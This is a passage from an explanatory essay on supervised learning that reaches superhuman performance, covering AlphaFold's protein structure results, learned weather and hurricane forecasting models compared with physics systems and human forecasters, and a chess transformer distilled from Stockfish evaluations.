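$$\text{GDT} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8),$$

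where $P_n$ is the percentage of residues within $n$ Å of their measured position. If 60% of residues lie within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 83.75. CASP treats a score above 90 as close to experimental quality.

In the fourteenth round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best method's was 2.8 Å. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. CASP also ranks entrants by adding up how many standard deviations each prediction lies above the average. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on that ranking, and the second-placed group, BAKER, scored 92.1.

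The contest's 87 scored protein domains (sections that fold as units) were a fairly small sample, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative among the training structures. The median error was 1.46 Å, higher than in the contest partly because these were whole chains, in which a small error in the angle between two domains misplaces many atoms.

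### Which people it beat

CASP accepts entries from automatic servers and from expert groups, who also use software but can inspect and adjust the predicted structures. The experts did better than the servers for much of the contest's history, though Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) noted in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that the gap was already closing. In CASP14, AlphaFold 2 outscored all the expert groups. One of those groups, MULTICOM, came seventh out of 146 entrants, according to *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction*.

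Expert judgement has since become less useful for single proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best individual entrant in the 2024 round, CASP16, was an automatic server that combined AlphaFold with more carefully built alignments.

Foldit, an online game in which volunteers fold protein models by hand, would give a more direct human baseline, but its players and AlphaFold have rarely competed on the same task. In spvincent's forum thread *CASP results*, a player says Foldit did not enter CASP13 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold competed. Foldit players later worked on CASP16 puzzles about small drug-like compounds. Neither round shows how the players would compare with AlphaFold at folding single proteins.

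Laboratory experiment is the most demanding baseline, and the results against it are mixed. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 predictions with electron density maps from X-ray experiments. Crystallographers fit a model of the atoms into such maps. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, while the crystallographers' models had 0.86. The procedure that produced the maps used AlphaFold but not the crystallographers' models, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

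Some difference is unavoidable, because a protein's shape depends slightly on how its molecules pack in the crystal. Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different ways, and found a median difference of 0.6 Å. On a larger set of 215 proteins, the median difference between AlphaFold's prediction and the laboratory structure was 1.0 Å. Side chains are the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's chain and often do its chemical work. About 7% of those that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence clearly contradicted the data, compared with 2% for the crystal pairs.

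Confidence scores help, but they are not a guarantee:

| Predicted confidence | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

These results seem to conflict with Kryshtafovych and colleagues' conclusion that, for most single proteins, agreement is about as high as experimental uncertainty allows. The scoring method may partly explain this. The strictest threshold in GDT, CASP's main measure, is 1 Å, so a prediction with every residue 0.9 Å out of place would still score 100. GDT therefore barely distinguishes 0.6 Å from 1.0 Å, a difference that can matter in drug design.

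In some cases, the prediction was at least as good as the laboratory's structure. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three CASP14 proteins that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that infers structure from the magnetic behaviour of atoms. For two of them, AlphaFold's model fitted the NMR data at least as well as the laboratory's own structure did. In CASP16, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three experimental structures. This is possible because a deposited structure is someone's interpretation of noisy data, and a model that learns from many thousands of these structures can average out some of their errors, much as a low-temperature imitator averages out the errors of its demonstrators.

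Imperfect predictions are still useful to crystallographers. An X-ray experiment loses part of the information needed to reconstruct the structure, and a good enough guess at the protein's shape can recover it. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by DeepMind staff, describes a test on 215 proteins for which the original laboratories had needed extra experiments, probably because no earlier model was close enough. AlphaFold's predictions were good enough for 208 of them.

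AlphaFold 2 is superhuman in the sense that, given only sequences and earlier structures, it predicts the shape of a single protein better than any team of experts could with the software of 2020, and does so in minutes. Its predictions don't consistently match a good crystal structure. Its coverage is a separate advantage. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) note in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of laboratory work had produced structures for 17% of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold gives a prediction for nearly all human proteins, though only 36% of the residues reach a confidence above 90.

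### Complexes, small molecules and RNA

Most proteins work with other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 was designed for single chains. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* explains that a simpler module, the Pairformer, replaces AlphaFold 2's Evoformer. AlphaFold 3 also generates its structures by diffusion, in which a network learns to recover measured atom positions from copies with random noise added. The measured positions are still the labels, so this is also supervised prediction.

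AlphaFold 3 brought only a modest gain on single proteins in CASP16. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models had the right overall fold for every target, which had already been nearly true before. AlphaFold 3 did better on small molecules, outperforming every participating group, though the targets were fairly easy. Complexes of several proteins remain difficult. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy.

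An antibody and the molecule it binds usually have no shared evolutionary history, so the alignments contain no correlated mutations across the surface where they meet. Without this information, predictions are less accurate and experts regain some of their advantage. *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era* reports that in CAPRI, a sister contest for protein complexes, human predictors still outperformed AI on difficult targets, particularly those with antibodies and nucleic acids. In CASP16, one group made progress on antibodies by combining AlphaFold with older physics-based methods, but its scores were still poor on three of the eight targets.

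In CASP16, deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods did, and both did badly when no related structure was available. For one typical RNA molecule, the closest prediction reproduced almost all the standard base pairs but none of the six unusual ones.

According to CASP (2026), the 2024 results suggest a performance plateau. CASP17 focuses on the weak areas, including antibodies, RNA and proteins that take several shapes. The prediction period ended in September 2026. The organisers plan to release the assessments the day before the conference opens on 30 November.

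### How much was data and how much was design

AlphaFold's rivals in CASP14 could use the same public archive of structures, and several of them also used the large sequence database made for AlphaFold. So most of the gap between 0.96 Å and 2.8 Å must come from the network's design, its training procedure and DeepMind's computing resources, rather than from differences in data.

Data were still essential. Jumper and colleagues reran their finished models on the CASP14 proteins with smaller alignments. Leaving out either of two databases of sequences from environmental samples, such as soil and seawater, lowered the average GDT score by less than 1 point, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points. The scores of most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. This fits the paper's finding that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences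 and improves little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape but depends on it much less to refine the details.

Experiments with parts of the network suggest that no single idea explains the design's success. A network with only one of the two kinds of triangle update still produced accurate structures, but having both was better. A conventional physics program adjusts the final structure to remove impossible bond angles and clashing atoms, though this doesn't make the structure more accurate by the usual measures. The network also learned to form hydrogen bonds, which hold much of a protein together, even though no term in the loss rewarded them.

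AlphaFold's designers therefore built in some geometry but very few facts about particular proteins. Jumper and colleagues say that this geometry lets the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data". Relying on it weakens AlphaFold's support for the sufficiency claim, because a plainer network might have needed far more structures than laboratories had measured. It doesn't affect the non-necessity claim, because the geometry doesn't involve reward or agency.

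Prediction from measurements has so far failed for RNA, which might look like a counterexample to the claim that supervised prediction is sufficient for superhuman performance. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the failure.

Inc. Russia reports that a group of drug companies gave OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, more training data without changing its architecture. They used 20,167 confidential structures of proteins bound to drug-like and other small molecules, while the public archive may contain only about 10,000 such structures. On 1,056 test cases, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and outsiders can't test the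 model, but the result supports the view that missing data caused at least part of the weakness on small molecules.

### Does it understand the physics?

A model could predict the structures of natural proteins well by learning the forces that fold them, or by learning which shapes go with which sequence families in the archive of measured structures. These two approaches can give different predictions for unusual proteins.

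Fold-switching proteins are one test of structure prediction. The same chain can settle into two quite different folds, sometimes depending on its surroundings, but AlphaFold 2 is designed to produce one structure for each sequence. CASP16 included a few targets with several shapes. Without a related structure as a template, predictions tended to be poor, and the details of the alternative shapes were usually inaccurate.

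Kovalevskiy and colleagues reply that users can often get AlphaFold to produce a second shape. One method splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and makes a prediction from each. Another shrinks the alignment and supplies a template in the desired shape, which largely provides the answer. The first method is better evidence that the network has information about both shapes, but someone still has to decide which of the resulting structures are real.

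Predicting how changes to a protein's chain affect its structure is a harder test. Yuan and colleagues note earlier findings that AlphaFold 2 is insensitive to mutations and to cuts in the chain, and one CASP16 target may be an example. The laboratory had measured the structure of a shortened piece of a protein from a bird virus, in which the cut end folds back and joins a flat sheet of strands. Most entrants' models showed the cut end as a long helix pointing outwards, as it might be in the full protein. Four of the five models from one group, which is known for generating very large numbers of candidates, had roughly the right shape. Yuan and colleagues think the cut caused the change in shape, and a study of similar proteins in related viruses supports this.

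Evidence also suggests that the network has learned something about physics. In an experiment described by Kovalevskiy and colleagues, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold wrong or partly wrong structures for a protein as templates, with no evolutionary information, and ranked the structures by AlphaFold's confidence. The ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the true order of quality and was better than that of ROSETTA, a long-established program that estimates a structure's energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold had learned an energy function, a way to judge how well a sequence suits a shape, and that it needs the alignment mainly to find good candidates. Yuan and colleagues add that AlphaFold can predict a small fraction of natural proteins accurately with no alignment.

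This makes pure memorisation unlikely, but judging shapes for natural sequences is easier than predicting what an altered sequence will do. Jumper and colleagues describe the network as learning to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive. Some proteins, for example, fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that gives blood its colour. AlphaFold 2 can predict their folded shape although its input doesn't mention the haem. The prediction matches the archive, because laboratories deposit the protein with its haem, but the bare chain would not fold that way alone. For most natural proteins, the structure likely to appear in the archive is also the one the chain would form alone. The prediction is more likely to differ from the chain's real shape when a chemist has cut or mutated the chain, because the search for relatives still returns mostly the natural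 family, with its natural shape.

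## Weather forecasting from the record of past weather

Weather services record the state of the atmosphere around the clock, and each day's record supplies the correct answer for every forecast of that day. By comparison, each of AlphaFold's labels took a laboratory months or years of work. Models that learned from the weather record now outperform the best physics-based systems on most measures. One of them has also predicted the paths of hurricanes better than the US government's forecasters at most lead times.

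### How a conventional forecast works

The conventional method is numerical weather prediction. It starts from an estimate of temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid around the Earth. A supercomputer uses the equations of physics to calculate what these values will be a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation from the result until the forecast covers ten days or more. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the IFS's high-resolution run, HRES, as the best system in operation for producing a single forecast.

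Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only part of the atmosphere. Before starting a forecast, ECMWF fills the gaps by taking a short forecast it made a few hours earlier and adjusting it to fit the new measurements. This process is called data assimilation, and the resulting estimate of the atmosphere's state is called an analysis. Small errors in the analysis grow over time, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 predict rain in Lisbon on Friday, the estimated chance of rain is 30%.

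This method improves with faster computers and better equations, but Lam and colleagues point out that it can't learn directly from the large archives of past weather. Experts have to work out each improvement themselves.

### Labels that include hindsight

A reanalysis applies data assimilation to past decades. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced by combining old observations with one version of its physics model. ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere at every point on a grid spaced at 0.25° of latitude and longitude. Taking four snapshots a day from 1979 to 2017 yields about 57,000 snapshots.

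A model learning to forecast the weather on 11 May from the weather on 1 May is trained to match ERA5's record for 11 May, which draws on measurements from that day. No forecaster had those measurements on 1 May, so forecasters' skill does not limit the model's. According to Lam and colleagues, ERA5's estimates for midnight and noon even use observations from up to nine hours later.

ERA5 also contains a lot of physics that people worked out. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe it as the output of a physical model with relatively small adjustments to fit observations. Its labels are therefore partly measured labels and partly engine labels. But in a reanalysis, new observations correct the physics model every few hours, whereas in a ten-day forecast its errors build up uncorrected. A network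 that learns from ERA5 can thus avoid some of the errors that the same physics model makes when it runs on its own.

Most AI models also need a physics-based analysis as the starting point for each new forecast, but the first models to forecast directly from observations have begun to appear (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026). One of them, GraphDOP (cited in *Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere*, 2026), both learns from observations and starts its forecasts from them, though its developers describe it only as a step "towards" skilful forecasts. The strongest results so far come from models that learned from analyses, so these results show that learning can improve on human-built physics but not that it can replace it.

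### GraphCast

Google's GraphCast, published in *Science* in 2023, takes as input the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. Each state has 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points, or about 236 million numbers. The network predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input to predict the next six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The forecast takes under a minute on one specialised chip, while HRES takes around an hour on a supercomputer.

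Leaving out some details of the averaging, the training loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i w_i\,(\hat x_{i,n} - x_{i,n})^2,$$

where $\hat x_{i,n}$ is the forecast of value $i$ after $n$ steps, $x_{i,n}$ is ERA5's record of it, and $w_i$ is a weight that depends on height. Lam and colleagues raised $N$ from 1 to 12 during training, so that by the end the loss covered three days.

Training over several steps is still supervised prediction, because the recorded values $x_{i,n}$ are constants in the formula. Suppose that during training GraphCast forecast a storm over Spain, but the storm had actually crossed Portugal. The recorded path would stay the same, and the correction would push the forecast west. Forecasts can affect share prices, for example, but they do not affect the weather.

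Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 targets, each pairing one of 69 quantities with one of 20 lead times (how far ahead the forecast is). They tested on 2018, a year outside the training data. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of the targets. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had the lowest weights in the training loss. When the two highest levels of the atmosphere were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining 1,180 targets.

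Two choices made this comparison fairer. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the state each HRES run starts from. Scoring HRES against ERA5 would have given it an error before its forecast began. They also started GraphCast's forecasts only at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, when ERA5 includes observations from up to three hours later, as the operational analysis does. At 00:00 or 12:00 UTC, GraphCast would have had six more hours of future observations than HRES.

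### Why squared error blurs a forecast

GraphCast's loss gives it one advantage over HRES that has little to do with understanding weather. Suppose a storm will either hit a town with winds of 100 km/h or stay at sea and leave the town with winds of 20 km/h, and today's data make the two equally likely. The expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is

$$\tfrac12(100-f)^2 + \tfrac12(20-f)^2 = (f-60)^2 + 1600.$$

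If the wind is equally likely to be 20 or 100 km/h, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 60 km/h, even though that speed will not occur. Forecasting 100 km/h has an even chance of being exactly right, but its expected squared error is 3,200, twice as high. On a map, the same averaging turns a compact storm whose position is uncertain into a weak storm spread over a wide area.

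Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier at longer lead times, particularly after training on more steps. The equations in HRES do not cause this blurring. To check whether blurring explained GraphCast's advantage, they blurred each system's forecasts with a filter fitted to minimise that system's error. GraphCast still outperformed HRES on 88.0% of the targets, so blurring accounts for little of its advantage.

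A model that outputs probabilities does not have to average the two outcomes. One way to train it is with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the model's forecast and $y$ is what happened, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

and lower is better. An ensemble whose members all give 60 km/h scores 40 whichever way the storm goes. If half the members give 100 and half give 20, the first term is still 40 but the second takes off 20, so the score is 20. More generally, if the true chance of a hit is $p$ and a share $q$ of the members show one, the expected score is

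$$80\,\big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big],$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. The training therefore favours an ensemble whose members disagree exactly as often as the facts warrant.

Diffusion, which AlphaFold 3 also uses, is another way to avoid averaging. The trained network starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time. In the storm example, its estimate is still near 60 at first. Once the partly cleaned value has drifted to, say, 90, a true value of 100 is much more likely than 20, and the remaining steps move towards 100. Other starting noise leads to 20, so repeated runs produce an ensemble of distinct, sharp forecasts.

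Google's GenCast, published in *Nature* in 2024, works this way. It advances in 12-hour steps and produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that it outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduced a later Google model, FGN, which trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead, and used GenCast as the baseline. Google calls the operational version WeatherNext 2. Both methods compare forecasts with recorded weather, so they are supervised prediction.

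### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF now runs learned models alongside its physics model. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) went into operation in February 2025 as a single forecast. ECMWF added a 51-member ensemble, AIFS ENS, on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded the physics model and both versions of AIFS on 12 May 2026.

ECMWF reports that the first version of AIFS ENS improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* also lists weaknesses. The model was worse at predicting temperature high in the atmosphere, and its advantage for rainfall at weather stations lasted only for the first half of the forecast. At short lead times, it could score worse than the physics ensemble when ECMWF compared both with the physics model's own analyses, but not when ECMWF compared them with measurements from stations and balloons. An analysis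 contains some of the physics model's biases, so it can make that model's forecasts look better than they are.

The physics model is improving too. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports 10% smaller errors in the ensemble's forecasts of surface temperature and wind.

Some of the learned models' advantage comes from correcting simple faults in the physics forecast. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, made three days ahead. WeatherNext 2 had a 25% lower CRPS than the physics ensemble, and the operational version of GenCast had a 17% lower one. They also applied a basic statistical correction to the physics ensemble, of the kind weather services routinely use, fitted on its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. This alone lowered the ensemble's CRPS by 14%, reducing WeatherNext 2's advantage over it to about 13%.

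### Human forecasters and hurricanes

ECMWF's physics model is a program that people built, so beating it is not the same as beating human forecasters. Forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) allow a comparison with people. Every six hours, its forecasters study the output of many models and issue an official forecast of each storm's position and maximum wind. After the season, the NHC checks these forecasts against its best reconstruction of what each storm did.

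The center first used AI models in its operations in the 2025 season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the ensemble mean of Google DeepMind's hurricane model for the same storms and times. Each cell gives the official forecast's average error first and Google's second. Track errors are in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

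| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

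Google's model was better than the forecasters at predicting where storms would go. Its track error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 18% (about 28 km) smaller than theirs, and its track error four days ahead in the eastern Pacific was 27% smaller. The forecasters were better at predicting wind speed in the eastern Pacific, and the two were close in the Atlantic.

These averages come from a small number of storms. The Atlantic comparison includes 193 forecasts at 12 hours but only 59 at five days, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors. The averages also leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because Google's model was not yet available.

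The official forecasters began using the AI models as guidance during the season, as they gained experience with them, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). So at most lead times, Google's model predicted tracks better than experts who had many other models and could increasingly consult Google's too. Without Google's model, the experts would probably have done somewhat worse.

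Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the hurricane center and Colorado State University to develop the model. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, told the station that such models find patterns in the historical record "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own".

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model also had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025, but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity.

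Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives Franklin's preliminary data for 2026 up to 6 September, with the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. In these data, Google's model had a smaller average track error than the official forecast and every other publicly available model.

### Weather without precedent

A model that learns from past weather might fail on weather unlike any in its training data. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a model that, like GraphCast, makes a single forecast. They dropped every ERA5 sample from 1979 to 2015 in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, and about a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and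 on a set that kept the strong storms but had the same amount of data removed at random. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

They then tested the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, with pressures below 970 hPa. The versions trained on the full and randomly reduced data forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they underestimated it. The version trained without strong storms produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hPa. When a storm was already past the 988 hPa threshold at the start of a forecast, this version predicted that it would weaken. It did about as well as the others on ordinary weather and storm tracks, and randomly reducing the data caused no such failure, so the missing storms were the cause.

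Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the network without strong storms from one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions could still forecast Category 5 storms in that basin, though less well than the version trained on the full data. The network had therefore learned something from strong tropical storms elsewhere that applied to the basin left out. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in every training set but didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

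This is better evidence about the sufficiency claim than AlphaFold's difficulties with RNA, where researchers proposed missing data as the explanation after the failure. Here the experimenters chose in advance which data to remove, and the model failed where they had removed it. The result also supports measuring a dataset's richness by the range of situations it covers as well as by its size. But FourCastNet is an older model, and none of these versions produced probabilities.

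Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, searched the real record for unprecedented events. For each land grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, they counted 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. One heatwave can produce many cases because it covers many grid points. They compared HRES with GraphCast and two other AI models that make single forecasts, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi.

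Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES at most lead times, but on the record-breaking cases HRES beat all three AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated those that occurred, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They found the same pattern in 2018.

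Wessel and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair. GraphCast's training makes it forecast an average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of them, while HRES forecasts a single possible outcome. They add that selecting cases in which a record occurred favours a system that tends to forecast extremes. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the second objection, and found that HRES still did better when they instead selected cases in which both systems had forecast a record.

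The storm example suggests that blurring can't fully explain HRES's lead on record days. Suppose HRES forecast one of the two equally likely outcomes at random. On days when the storm hits, it would be exactly right half the time and 80 km/h too low the other half, for a mean squared error of 3,200. The blurred forecast, which averages the two outcomes, would always be 40 km/h too low on those days, for an error of 1,600, so it should do better even on the extreme days alone. The AI models' averages may have been too low, as the idea of a soft cap implies. HRES may also have had better information about those days, or its forecasts may have tended to be too high.

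Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because both forecast probabilities. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat in 2022, forecast three days ahead, was 24% better than the physics ensemble's. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The statistically corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast records too often.

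The result depends partly on which analysis is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The scores above use the operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned both of its models. Results were mixed against ERA5, with the physics ensemble better at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was again better than the physics ensemble at forecasting records, by 10% at a lead time of three days and 19% at three and a half days.

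These results answer the criticism only for heat in one year. They do not cover record cold or wind, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that the models have trouble extrapolating. Physics World (2026) reports that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke expect probabilistic models to have similar limits and are testing them.

Probabilistic models still have a weakness in forecasting hurricane winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN with ECMWF's physics ensemble on tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the storm's position better for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble came closer to the reference. The labels may be part of the cause, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and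 the wind speeds in both models' forecasts stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis. Changing the loss would not fix an error that comes from the labels, since the loss only measures how well the forecasts match them.

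## Chess learned from a stronger engine's evaluations

Some chess networks learn from labels that come entirely from another program, whereas ERA5's labels come partly from a physics model. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each possible move. The network plays at grandmaster level in fast games against people without searching through possible continuations. Stockfish, which does search, still beats it easily.

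### What a Stockfish label contains

Stockfish judges a move by working out what could follow it. It considers the opponent's replies, its own answers to them, and so on, and then estimates who stands better at the end of each line. It assumes that both sides choose what is best for themselves. If $s_{ab}$ is the position after move $a$ and reply $b$, the value of the move is

$$Q(s,a) = \min_b \max_{a'} Q(s_{ab},a'),$$

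and the calculation repeats until the engine stops and makes an estimate.

Suppose White can either capture a pawn or make a quiet move. After the capture, Black has three replies, which leave White with winning chances of 70%, 65% and 10%. Black will choose the third, so the capture is worth 10%. After the quiet move, Black's replies leave White with 60%, 58% and 55%, so that move is worth 55%. A network that learns to output 10% for the capture has to detect the danger from the position alone. Researchers call this kind of learning distilling the search into the network.

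Ruoss and colleagues collected 10 million human games played on Lichess, a free chess site, in February 2023. They used only the positions from these games, about 530 million, and ignored the players' moves. Stockfish 16 then evaluated every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each, which produced 15.3 billion labels. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to do this. The resulting dataset is called ChessBench.

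Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts this into a chance of winning:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\times\,\text{centipawns}}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to about a 59% chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, so 59% falls in the 76th. Their largest network is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters. It receives a position and a possible move, and assigns a probability to each bin. Training raises the probability of the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate and, to a lesser extent, the probabilities of neighbouring bins. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move, calculates the expected chance of winning from each set of probabilities, and picks the move with the highest.

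### Three things to predict

Instead of the value of each move, a network can be trained to predict the value of a position. The program then tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off. A third option is ordinary imitation, where the network predicts only Stockfish's top move. Ruoss and colleagues compared the three using small networks of 9 million parameters. The table gives ratings relative to the network trained by imitation.

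| Target | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When all three networks learned from the same games, the one that predicted the value of each move was strongest, because each position gave it about 30 labels instead of one. With 40 million labels each, the two value predictors were equally strong, but the imitator was still about 250 points behind because its labels contain less information. A label that gives only Stockfish's chosen move doesn't show whether another move was a blunder or almost as good. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of this gap, but they didn't test it.

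Better labels made little difference at this size. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move left the small network's puzzle score about the same (83.3%, compared with 84.0%). The variety of positions mattered far more. The dataset contains each position once, but real games often repeat the same openings. Sampling positions as often as they occur in real games lowered the puzzle score from 83.3% to 49.9%.

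### The ratings and their pools

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games (a few minutes per player) against people on Lichess. Against bots, which are programs that play on the site, it reached only 2299. The version of Stockfish that produced the labels reached 2713 against bots. Comparing 2895 with 2713 would suggest that the student had overtaken its teacher, but an Elo rating measures results against a particular pool of opponents. Within the pool of bots, Stockfish is 414 points ahead, and the network's expected score against it is

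$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{414/400}} \approx 0.084,$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. So the network should score about 8 points in 100 games. Stockfish's rating against bots comes from only 30 games, but a separate tournament with 400 games per pair of programs gave almost the same gap, 412 points.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network's rating is almost 600 points lower against bots:

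- People and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two sets of ratings may not match.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably.
- People usually resign hopeless games, while bots make the network finish them.

The network has trouble finishing games because the labels give every forced checkmate the same value of 100%. If it rates mate in three and mate in five equally, it may switch between plans and never complete either. The researchers therefore had the program play Stockfish's choice among the network's top five moves when the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations confirmed this. The rated player thus had some help from a search engine, but only in games it was already winning. The program also checked for draws by repetition, because the network's input is only the current position.

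The rating against people comes from 174 games. It shows that the network can beat most people at blitz, but not that it can beat the best. Longer games would probably favour people, who can use the extra time to think, while the network does the same calculation regardless of the time available.

### Where the strength came from

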